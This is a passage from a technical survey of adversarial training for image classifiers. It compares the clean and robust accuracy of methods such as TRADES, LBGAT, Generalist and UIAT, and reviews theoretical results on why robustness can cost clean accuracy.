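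The loss also grows with the budget. When Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with TRADES, clean accuracy was 82.45% at 8/255, 79.37% at 12/255 and 74.89% at 16/255. AutoAttack accuracy at the same budgets fell from 48.88% to 31.84% and then 18.70%. A model trained for one budget gives some protection at others. The standard CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept 71.43% accuracy against AutoAttack at 2/255, but 13.70% at 16/255.

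### Why CIFAR-100 loses more

Adversarial training loses more than twice as many points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same image size and number of training images. Part of this difference comes from measuring the loss in points. Relative to the original error rate, the increase is smaller on CIFAR-100, where the error rate roughly doubles from 20.70% to 43.27%, than on CIFAR-10, where it more than triples from 4.57% to 14.90%.

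Explanations for the larger loss in points are mostly inference. One possible cause is the amount of data per class, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. With fewer examples, the model has less evidence about where the balls of unseen images will lie. Levi and Kontorovich suggest that diverse data and few examples per class are "possibly" why their method is less robust on CIFAR-100. However, they were explaining robust accuracy, and their method gives perturbed images separate classes, so the explanation may not apply to the clean accuracy of standard training.

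Another possible explanation is that CIFAR-100's classes are more alike. It has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees, for example, so more images may lie close to a boundary, where a ball of radius 8/255 reaches into another class. The ordinary model's high error rate fits this explanation. These results can't distinguish the two explanations because CIFAR-100 has both more classes and fewer images in each. Training on a version of CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class would help tell them apart.

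A shortage of parameters seems less likely to be the main reason. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 19.2 points for ResNet-18 and 22.6 for the much larger WRN-34-10, because the larger network raised clean accuracy more under ordinary training than under adversarial training. These results come from two groups, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### Moving along the trade-off with TRADES

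The TRADES loss multiplies the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions by a weight β, so reducing the divergence by one unit lowers the total loss if it adds less than β units of cross-entropy on the clean image. Suppose one set of network weights gives a cross-entropy of 0.15 and a divergence of 0.50, and another gives 0.35 and 0.20. With β = 0.1, the first set has the lower total loss, 0.20 against 0.37. With β = 6, the second set does, 1.55 against 3.15. The two totals are equal at β = 2/3, and the second set has the lower loss for any larger β.

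In Mahdi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training (β = 0) has 94.52% clean accuracy and zero accuracy under AutoAttack. At β = 5, clean accuracy is 82.85% and AutoAttack accuracy is 48.84%. Levi and Kontorovich varied the weight for WRN-34-10, also using AutoAttack. They found that TRADES could not reach about 95% clean accuracy without losing almost all of its robustness, and that weights below 0.1 did not produce robust models at all. Developers can therefore use the weight to choose how much clean accuracy to give up, but not to get a robust model with nearly ordinary accuracy.

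Standard adversarial training has no such weight, and its results don't always lie on the TRADES curve. In Levi and Kontorovich's comparison, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training on both CIFAR-100 (58.24% clean, 24.90% robust) and SVHN (90.35% clean, 49.50% robust). On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 1.6 points higher and its clean accuracy 0.2 points lower. The ResNet-18 results above are less favourable to TRADES, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.9 points higher and whose clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

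A new method should do better than TRADES at every value of the weight β, because a method that raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness may only match what TRADES could achieve with a smaller β.

### Learning from a clean model's logits

Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) trains two networks together. One sees only clean images, and the other, which will be the robust model, sees only perturbed ones. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train the robust network to reproduce the other network's logits:

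$$\operatorname{MSE}\big(z^{\text{robust}}(x'),\, z^{\text{clean}}(x)\big) \;-\; \log p^{\text{clean}}_y(x)$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the two lists of logits. The second is the ordinary loss of the clean network. The robust network has no loss term that uses the label, so it learns about the label only through the clean network.

Logits carry more information than a label. For a picture of a dog, the clean network might give "dog" a logit of 6, "cat" 4 and "truck" −3, from which the robust network can learn that cat is a much more reasonable mistake than truck. Cui and colleagues argue that without this information, an adversarially trained model can confuse a dog with a truck, because an attacker can push an image towards any class.

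The target still puts the perturbed dog in the "dog" region, so the boundary remains shared. The robust network never trains on the clean image, but Cui and colleagues reason that moving the worst point into the right class should move the clean image there too. In an earlier version, they trained the clean network first, then froze it. Training both together lets the clean network move towards a boundary that the robust network can match more easily.

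On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10 and a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), LBGAT reached 88.22% clean accuracy and 57.55% accuracy against 20-step PGD. TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% and 56.61%. LBGAT's guiding network was a ResNet-18, so it didn't need to be as large as the robust one.

### Averaging separately trained learners

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, also train two networks, but combine their weights instead of their predictions. One learner trains on clean images and the other on PGD examples with the original labels. They share an architecture, and each can have its own learning rate, optimiser and data augmentation. After every step, the algorithm updates a third set of weights, the global learner:

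$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_r + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_n\big)$$

Here $\theta_r$ and $\theta_n$ are the weights of the robust and clean learners, and $\gamma$ sets how much each contributes. The two learners first train alone for a number of epochs (passes through the data). They then restart from the global learner at regular intervals, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. After training, only the global learner makes predictions. It is a single network with the original classes, so it has a shared boundary too.

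Wang and Wang prove that the global learner's expected loss is at most that of any fixed set of weights plus two terms, one that shrinks as the two learners get better at their own tasks and one that shrinks with longer training. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The bound also doesn't show that any single set of weights does well on both tasks, so it doesn't rule out a real conflict between them. *Generalist++* (2025) adds a proof that the averaged model is no more sensitive to changes in the training data than the separate learners are.

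### Inverse adversarial examples

TRADES and MART pull the prediction on a perturbed image towards the prediction on the clean one, which is unhelpful when the clean prediction is wrong. Dong and colleagues replace the clean image in this comparison with an inverse adversarial example, an image that the algorithm changes slightly to lower the loss. If the model gives a clean picture of a cat 45% for "cat" and 55% for "dog", a small change in the helpful direction might raise "cat" to 70%. Universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT) uses that better prediction as the target:

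$$-\log p_y(x') \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction on the inverse example, averaged with those from earlier epochs to reduce noise. Dong and colleagues set λ to 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and limited the helpful change to 4/255. Finding a separate change for each image would take nearly as long as the attack, so UIAT keeps one change per class and improves it by one step with each batch. On CIFAR-10, a version with one change per image reached 83.97% clean and 48.33% AutoAttack accuracy. Switching to one change per class raised clean accuracy to 85.19% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.63%. The full method also averages predictions over epochs and keeps the network's internal features for the inverse example close to those for the clean image and far from those for the perturbed one. With these additions, it reached 85.01% clean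 and 49.11% AutoAttack accuracy.

In UIAT, a larger λ raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When both models were trained with a budget of 8/255, UIAT was more robust than TRADES against attacks up to that budget but less robust against larger ones.

### How the three methods compare

The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The WRN-34-10 rows come from Levi and Kontorovich, and the ResNet-18 rows come from Dong and colleagues. All the SVHN models are 18-layer networks.

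| Method | Network for CIFAR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WRN-34-10 | 85.10% / 51.52% | 56.73% / 24.12% | 89.90% / 45.25% |
| LBGAT | WRN-34-10 | 88.22% / 52.86% | 60.64% / 29.33% | 91.80% / 40.83% |
| Generalist | WRN-34-10 | 91.03% / 52.91% | 62.97% / 23.96% | 94.11% / 45.41% |
| Standard | ResNet-18 | 83.80% / 47.68% | 57.39% / 23.18% | 92.46% / 46.07% |
| UIAT | ResNet-18 | 85.01% / 49.11% | 59.55% / 25.73% | 93.28% / 52.45% |

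Levi and Kontorovich list the same UIAT figures beside their WRN-34-10 results. Those figures exactly match Dong and colleagues' results on ResNet-18, a smaller network, so the comparison makes UIAT look weaker than it is. UIAT improves both measures on every dataset compared with standard training on ResNet-18, but it recovers only 1 to 2 points of clean accuracy.

Generalist recovers the most clean accuracy. It removes 57% of the loss on CIFAR-10, 61% on SVHN and 28% on CIFAR-100, while its AutoAttack accuracy is about as high as standard training's or higher. Generalist keeps one boundary per class, so if these figures hold up, a large part of the usual loss comes from the training method. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because Generalist averages weights over time, which helps standard training too. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues list 83.50% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack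 accuracy for standard training with weight averaging on PreAct ResNet-18. Compared with the same lead author's plain ResNet-18 result, AutoAttack accuracy is about 3 points higher, but clean accuracy is less than 1 point higher. So weight averaging may explain some of Generalist's robustness, but probably not most of its clean accuracy.

LBGAT does best on CIFAR-100, where it gains 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 5.2 points of robust accuracy. Its SVHN result is suspicious because the model scored 63.38% against PGD but only 40.83% against AutoAttack. That gap is more than 22 points, compared with about 4 for standard training. PGD evidently misses many of the model's adversarial examples, and the model is less robust against AutoAttack than the standard model.

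### Results from 2025 and 2026

Extra training images improve both clean and robust accuracy, so the fairest comparison is between methods that use only the original dataset. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues collected results for 18 such methods from 2020 to 2024, nearly all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy ranged from 78.71% to 88.31%. The method with the highest clean accuracy adapts the perturbation size to each image. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 44.32%, lower than that of standard adversarial training.

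MemLoss (2025) reuses the perturbed images that standard training discards. In a small two-dimensional problem, Mahdi and colleagues observed that the model could become vulnerable again to examples from the previous epoch. They therefore keep those examples and add a divergence term for them, with more weight on those the model still gets wrong. Added to TRADES on ResNet-18, this gave 83.08% clean and 49.79% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.81% and 24.24% on CIFAR-100. Adding it to HAT, a method that tries to avoid unnecessarily large margins, gave 85.51% and 49.24% on CIFAR-10, and 59.84% and 22.76% on CIFAR-100. These clean accuracies are still 9.0 and 14.3 points below ordinary training. Mahdi and colleagues chose the best epoch by its robustness on the test images, which biases the results slightly upward.

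*Robust Alignment* (2026) has the highest robust accuracy of these recent results. Wang and colleagues use weaker perturbations for images near the boundary and add a term that makes predictions change smoothly between perturbed versions of an image. Combined with weight averaging and other established techniques on PreAct ResNet-18, the method reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.92% and 28.08% on CIFAR-100. The closest competing method from 2025, RPAT, reached 82.27% and 50.75% on CIFAR-10, and 56.43% and 27.63% on CIFAR-100. The progress of both methods has been in robustness, as their clean accuracy is slightly lower than that of standard training with weight averaging alone, which reached 83.50% on CIFAR-10 and 57.26% on CIFAR-100.

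## When the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

None of the methods above brings a robust model back to ordinary clean accuracy. Better training or more data might close the gap, or it may be impossible for any classifier to be both accurate and robust on the data. In the two-point example, the model was too simple to represent a boundary that protected both points, but in other cases no such boundary exists.

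### Overlapping balls

If two examples of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them overlap. A classifier makes only one prediction at any point in the overlap, and that prediction is wrong for at least one of the two examples. The model therefore can't be robustly correct on both, however large it is and however much data it has.

When two examples from different classes have overlapping ε-balls, robust accuracy is limited, but clean accuracy doesn't always fall. If the examples are between ε and 2ε apart, the boundary can enclose the whole ball of one and still leave the other on its correct side. If they are less than ε apart, each lies inside the other's ball, so protecting one means misclassifying the other even without an attack. At the usual budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images that close would differ by less than 8 in every pixel value on the 0–255 scale and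 look almost identical.

In a distribution of examples, both classes can occur at the same point. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable class at each point, which gives it the lowest possible clean error. But its boundary may pass through a region with many examples, where an attacker can push many of them across.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

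When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to reach the highest clean accuracy.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature towards the other class, moving its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is safe, because flipping it takes a change of 2. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ satisfies

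$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches 95% on both.

The 19 is the ratio between the sizes of two groups of inputs. After the attack, a positive example whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an unperturbed negative example whose reliable feature is wrong. To resist the attack, the classifier has to call both positive, so it misclassifies the negative ones. These make up only 5% of the negative class, but the attacker can make 95% of the positive class look like them. Giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy therefore raises robust accuracy by at most 95/5 = 19 points.

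The bound holds for every classifier, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$), ordinary training gives a linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it 95% for both.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that on some benchmarks people are less accurate than the best models, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. This is their reply to the objection that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, since people classify images accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may still depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them.

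### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the balls in real image datasets overlap. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance they found.

| Dataset | Between test and training images | Between training images | Budget ε |
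|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is greater than 2ε, though Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad examples. In SVHN, for instance, they removed three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate pair with conflicting labels.

They then proved that if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to a budget of $r$. This classifier predicts the class whose nearest member is closest. An example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. An attack of size $r$ leaves it at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from every other, so no other class can become closer than its own. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is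 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, whereas Yang and colleagues measured only samples. They acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because they found none between the test and training sets. They also point out that Tsipras and colleagues' distribution doesn't have separated classes, because normal distributions extend without limit, and that the bound applies only when the budget is at least 2η.

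But a sample from that distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost certainly differ by a lot in at least one. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair from different classes would be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is only 0.12. The classes would look well separated, yet no classifier could have both 99% clean and 20% robust accuracy. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 between two CIFAR-10 images likewise means only that one of their 3,072 values differs by 54/255. So the measurements show that overlapping balls in the training set aren't what lowers clean accuracy, but they can't rule out weak features as the cause.

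Yang and colleagues blame the training methods instead. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 99.84% clean accuracy on training images and 83.51% on test images, a much larger gap than under ordinary training (100% and 93.81%). They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy against ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout removed about half of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 86.43%.

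### Classifiers that are too simple

A robust classifier may exist but be more complicated than the ones that training considers. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example where each of $n$ coordinates equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

A linear classifier can add up the coordinates and predict the sign of the sum. With enough coordinates, it is almost always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can shift the sum by $0.5n$, far more than its average of $0.02n$. Using fewer coordinates limits how far the attacker can shift the sum but makes the classifier less accurate. With one coordinate, the clean and robust errors are both 49%. With three, the clean error falls to 48.5%, but the robust error rises to 86.7% because the prediction stays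 correct under attack only if all three coordinates are right.

Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The rounding undoes any change of up to 0.5 that doesn't land exactly on zero, so the robust error is as low as the clean error. The classifier with rounding isn't linear, so the trade-off exists only among the simple classifiers.

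Nakkiran also describes a problem that has no easy fix like rounding. The input is a random string of bits $z$, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ takes exponential time to compute. An extra input coordinate holds $\varepsilon\, g(z)$. An ordinary classifier can read that coordinate and never make a mistake, but if an attacker erases it, the classifier has to compute $g$ itself. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, but the problem only requires $g$ to be too hard for the networks that people actually train.

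### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doubt that simplicity explains the loss on CIFAR-10. They point to an adversarially trained network that classified 100% of the training images correctly, both clean and perturbed, but only 87.3% of the clean test images. The network evidently had enough capacity to fit the training set. This evidence is limited, however, because a boundary that is robust on all images could be much more complicated than one that is robust on the 50,000 training images.

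Their own explanation is a shortage of data. To isolate this effect, they designed a regression problem where the best predictor is both accurate and robust and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. A perturbation shifts an input slightly without changing its target, so the correct function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

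In an experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, a straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly, and ordinary training can find it from a few examples. Adversarial training also has to fit the flat steps around those examples, and the resulting curve does badly on whole numbers missing from the training set. The robust predictor had higher clean error than the ordinary one with 40 examples, but did better with 25,000, when the training set contained every whole number. When they made the target constant, so that the simplest predictor was already robust, adversarial training helped at every sample size.

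*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses linear regression to show that extra data can increase the error on clean data even when its labels are correct. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the smallest, which is (0, 0, 1). Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$, say with a variance of 10 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_1$, the average squared error on clean data rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough examples to determine all three weights, the error would be zero.

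On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows, and they extrapolate that it would vanish with enough data. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training helped clean accuracy most with few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it on the full datasets. Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss on MNIST and attribute the difference to how they initialised the network. These results don't settle whether the gap on CIFAR-10 would vanish with far more images.

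Extra unlabelled images can partly test whether the loss comes from a shortage of data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels the extra images, and a second model then trains on clean and perturbed versions of all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with noiseless targets, this never increases clean error compared with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy against 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, to 96.4%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6. A shortage of data therefore seems to cause a good part of the loss, but these images didn't eliminate it.

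### Two overlapping classes

A one-dimensional example shows a loss of clean accuracy that no amount of data can remove. A rare class with probability 0.2 and a common class with probability 0.8 follow normal distributions centred at +1 and −1, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move an input by up to ε = 0.5. The classifier predicts the rare class above some threshold $t$ and the common class below it.

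Clean error is lowest where an input is equally likely to come from either class:

$$0.2\,e^{-(t-1)^2/2} = 0.8\,e^{-(t+1)^2/2}$$

This simplifies to $2t = \ln 4$, so the best threshold is 0.693. An attacker moves rare examples down by 0.5 and common examples up by 0.5, which has the same effect as moving the class centres to +0.5 and −0.5. With the centres half as far apart, the best threshold doubles to 1.386, because the input now provides weaker evidence about the class and the classifier needs a higher value to predict the rare one.

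Moving the threshold from 0.693 to 1.386 raises the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6%. The first threshold minimizes clean error and the second minimizes robust error on the true distribution, so more data wouldn't help. A classifier that always predicts the common class has an error of 20% with or without an attack, so under attack it does better than the threshold with the lowest clean error.

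The conflict comes from unequal class sizes. If both classes were equally common, the best threshold would be 0 with or without an attacker, and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for mixtures of normal distributions and shows more generally that class imbalance can prevent one classifier from minimising both clean and robust error.

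With several features, clean and robust accuracy can conflict even when the classes are equally common. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a formula for the best robust classifier when the class centres are $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and both classes have covariance $\Sigma$. The best clean weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the best robust weights under an ℓ2 attack are $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the attack budget.

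For example, let one feature have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the positive class, and let another have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. They are equally informative, but a small attack can overwhelm the narrow one. The weights (1, 10) give the best clean accuracy. With a budget of 0.13, $\tau$ is about 0.1 and equal weights give the best robust accuracy. Switching to equal weights lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 86% and raises robust accuracy from 69% to 82%. The narrow feature plays the same role as Tsipras and colleagues' weak features.

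### A penalty on the boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe this trade-off geometrically. Let $A$ be the region where a two-class classifier predicts class 1. They show that

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

where $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the boundary error from the TRADES decomposition. It comes from two strips along the boundary, one with the class 1 examples just inside $A$ and one with the class 0 examples just outside it. The table shows both strips for the one-dimensional example.

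| Threshold | Clean error | Rare class, in its strip | Common class, in its strip | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 11.2% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| 1.386 | 13.7% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 18.6% |

The strips' probability divided by their width ε behaves like a perimeter. In two dimensions, a boundary of length $\ell$ through data of density $\rho$ adds roughly $\varepsilon\rho\ell$ to the error when ε is small, so a boundary through empty space adds nothing. Adversarial training therefore favours boundaries that are short or that run where data are sparse, and the resulting classifier will misclassify some clean examples if that shortens the boundary enough.

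The equation is exact for any two-class classifier and any measure of distance, but only if the loss counts mistakes. Neural networks train on cross-entropy and can't represent every region, so for them the equation is only a guide to the goal of adversarial training. Bungert and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes convex, with the same minimum, if the classifier can output any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

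Sometimes the penalty doesn't reduce clean accuracy. If both classes are equally likely throughout some area, the boundary can lie anywhere in it without changing the clean error, so there are many Bayes classifiers. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) shows that as ε shrinks to zero, the penalty approaches an ordinary perimeter weighted by the density of the data. Under certain conditions, adversarial training then selects the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

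### How far the boundary moves

If there is only one Bayes classifier, a positive budget can pull the robust boundary away from it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a limit on how far. Let $A_0$ be the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to class 1, and $A_\varepsilon$ the region that minimises robust error. Within any bounded part of the space,

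$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth} \end{cases}$$

The distance $d$ is the farthest any point of one region lies from the other, and the constants don't depend on ε. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(n+2)}$ in $n$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a budget of ε = 8/255, that expression equals 0.999, so it hardly shrinks as ε does.

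A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the two rates. Suppose adversarial training cuts off a corner at a distance $s$ from its tip. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $s$, which reduces the error caused by perturbations by about $\varepsilon s$. The corner has an area of about $s^2$, and inside it one class is more probable than the other by about $s$, so cutting it off adds about $s^3$ to the clean error. The reduction is larger than the increase until $s$ reaches about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. On a smooth curve, moving each unit of boundary by $s$ changes its length by about $s$ times the curvature. This reduces the error caused by perturbations by about $\varepsilon s$ and adds about $s^2$ to the clean error, so the boundary moves by about $\varepsilon$.

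The one-dimensional example follows the smooth rate. Its best robust threshold is $\ln 4 / (2(1-\varepsilon))$, which is $0.693\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ above the best clean one. With ε = 0.1, the threshold moves by 0.077, and clean error rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the classifier may use any region, so no limit on model size gets in the way.
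- The classifier exactly minimises the robust error, counted in mistakes.
- The densities of both classes are continuous, and the total density is positive everywhere.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities change at a bounded rate, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

Under the last condition, clean error rises as soon as the boundary moves away from its best position. The theorem does not cover Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, because that distribution's reliable feature takes only two values and so has no density. Their result also concerns a budget large enough to reverse every weak feature, whereas the new bounds are most informative when ε is small compared with the features of the distribution.

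For a classifier trained on a finite sample, Morris and colleagues prove the same rates with high probability, but they also assume a bounded space where both classes can occur at every point, the opposite of Yang and colleagues' separated classes. The proof needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $C$ is between 3/2 and 3. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the number has more than 6,900 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, particularly if natural images occupy a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't show this.

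High dimension also weakens the result for unlimited data. In the smooth case, $C_1$ grows in proportion to $d$ if the other properties of the distribution stay fixed. For CIFAR-10, $d\varepsilon$ is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is vacuous unless the remaining constant is below about 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that a small budget forces only a small change in a well-behaved problem, but not whether 8/255 is small for photographs.

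### Erasing or keeping a small region

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure the damage in errors instead of distance. They take the lowest possible clean error as a baseline and count how far a classifier's clean and robust errors exceed it. They call these amounts the ordinary and adversarial excess risk. If $B$ is the probability that an input lies within ε of a change in the prediction, then for every classifier

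$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{excess clean error} + B) \;\le\; \text{excess robust error} \;\le\; \text{excess clean error} + B$$

The proof treats each input separately. The attack changes nothing if the prediction is the same throughout the ball around the input, but if the prediction varies, the attacker can cause a mistake whatever the label is. The Bayes classifier is wrong at such an input at most half the time, so the excess robust error there is between one half and one. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.5 and a threshold of 1.386, the excess clean error is 2.5 points and $B$ is 9.4%, which sum to about 12 points. The excess robust error is 7.4 points, which is between half that sum and the full sum.

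Unlike the strips in Bungert and colleagues' equation, $B$ also includes examples that the classifier already gets wrong. $B$ depends only on where the inputs and the boundary lie, so it is easier to bound for a whole family of distributions.

Now suppose that class 1 is slightly more likely than class 0 in a small region of width $h$, surrounded by an area where class 0 is more likely. The classifier can erase the region by predicting class 0 throughout, or keep it and accept a boundary around it. Zhang, Peng and Yang describe how smooth the class probabilities are with an exponent β, where β = 1 means that they change at a bounded rate. In a region of width $h$, the probability of class 1 can then rise above one half by about $h^\beta$. Erasing the region therefore costs about $h \cdot h^\beta = h^{\beta+1}$ in clean error, while keeping it leaves inputs with a probability of about ε near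 a boundary. The unavoidable cost is about

$$\min\{h^{\beta+1},\, \varepsilon\}$$

Erasing a region adds less error than keeping it when the region's width $h$ is below about $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.1. Ignoring constants, erasing a region adds 0.0025 to the error if its width is 0.05 and 0.09 if its width is 0.3, while keeping it adds 0.01 in both cases.

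A distribution can contain many such regions, but a second exponent, α, limits their number. It describes how rare it is for both classes to be almost equally likely, so a larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. If αβ is less than 1, the worst distribution has an excess robust error of order $\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$, even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, this is $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, or about 0.03 when ε = 0.01. If αβ is greater than 1, the order is ε. Learning from a finite sample adds an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

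A developer may not be willing to erase all the regions that robustness would call for. Zhang, Peng and Yang therefore ask how robust a classifier can be if its excess clean error may not exceed a limit $b$. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, apart from constants and the error from limited data, the lowest excess robust error has three ranges:

| Limit on excess clean error | Lowest excess robust error | Value for ε = 0.01 |
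|---|---|---|
| $b \le \varepsilon^{3/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.10 for $b$ up to 0.001 |
| $\varepsilon^{3/2} < b \le \varepsilon^{3/4}$ | $\varepsilon\, b^{-1/3}$ | 0.046 at $b$ = 0.01 |
| $b > \varepsilon^{3/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.032 for $b$ above 0.032 |

With a very tight limit, the classifier has to keep almost every region. As the limit loosens, it can erase more regions, until further erasing no longer helps. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the robust error of the best available classifier likewise stayed nearly flat, then fell, then levelled off.

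The curve implies that one learning method can't always achieve the best possible rates for both errors. In one dimension with β = 1, α = 1/2 and $n$ examples, suppose the attacker's budget is $n^{-1/2}$. The best excess robust error is of order $n^{-3/8}$, but a method that also keeps its clean error at the best possible order can only achieve excess robust error of order $n^{-1/3}$. Both rates shrink to zero, and their ratio, $n^{1/24}$, grows slowly, from about 1.6 for 50,000 examples to 1.8 for a million.

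### Why the two theorems are compatible

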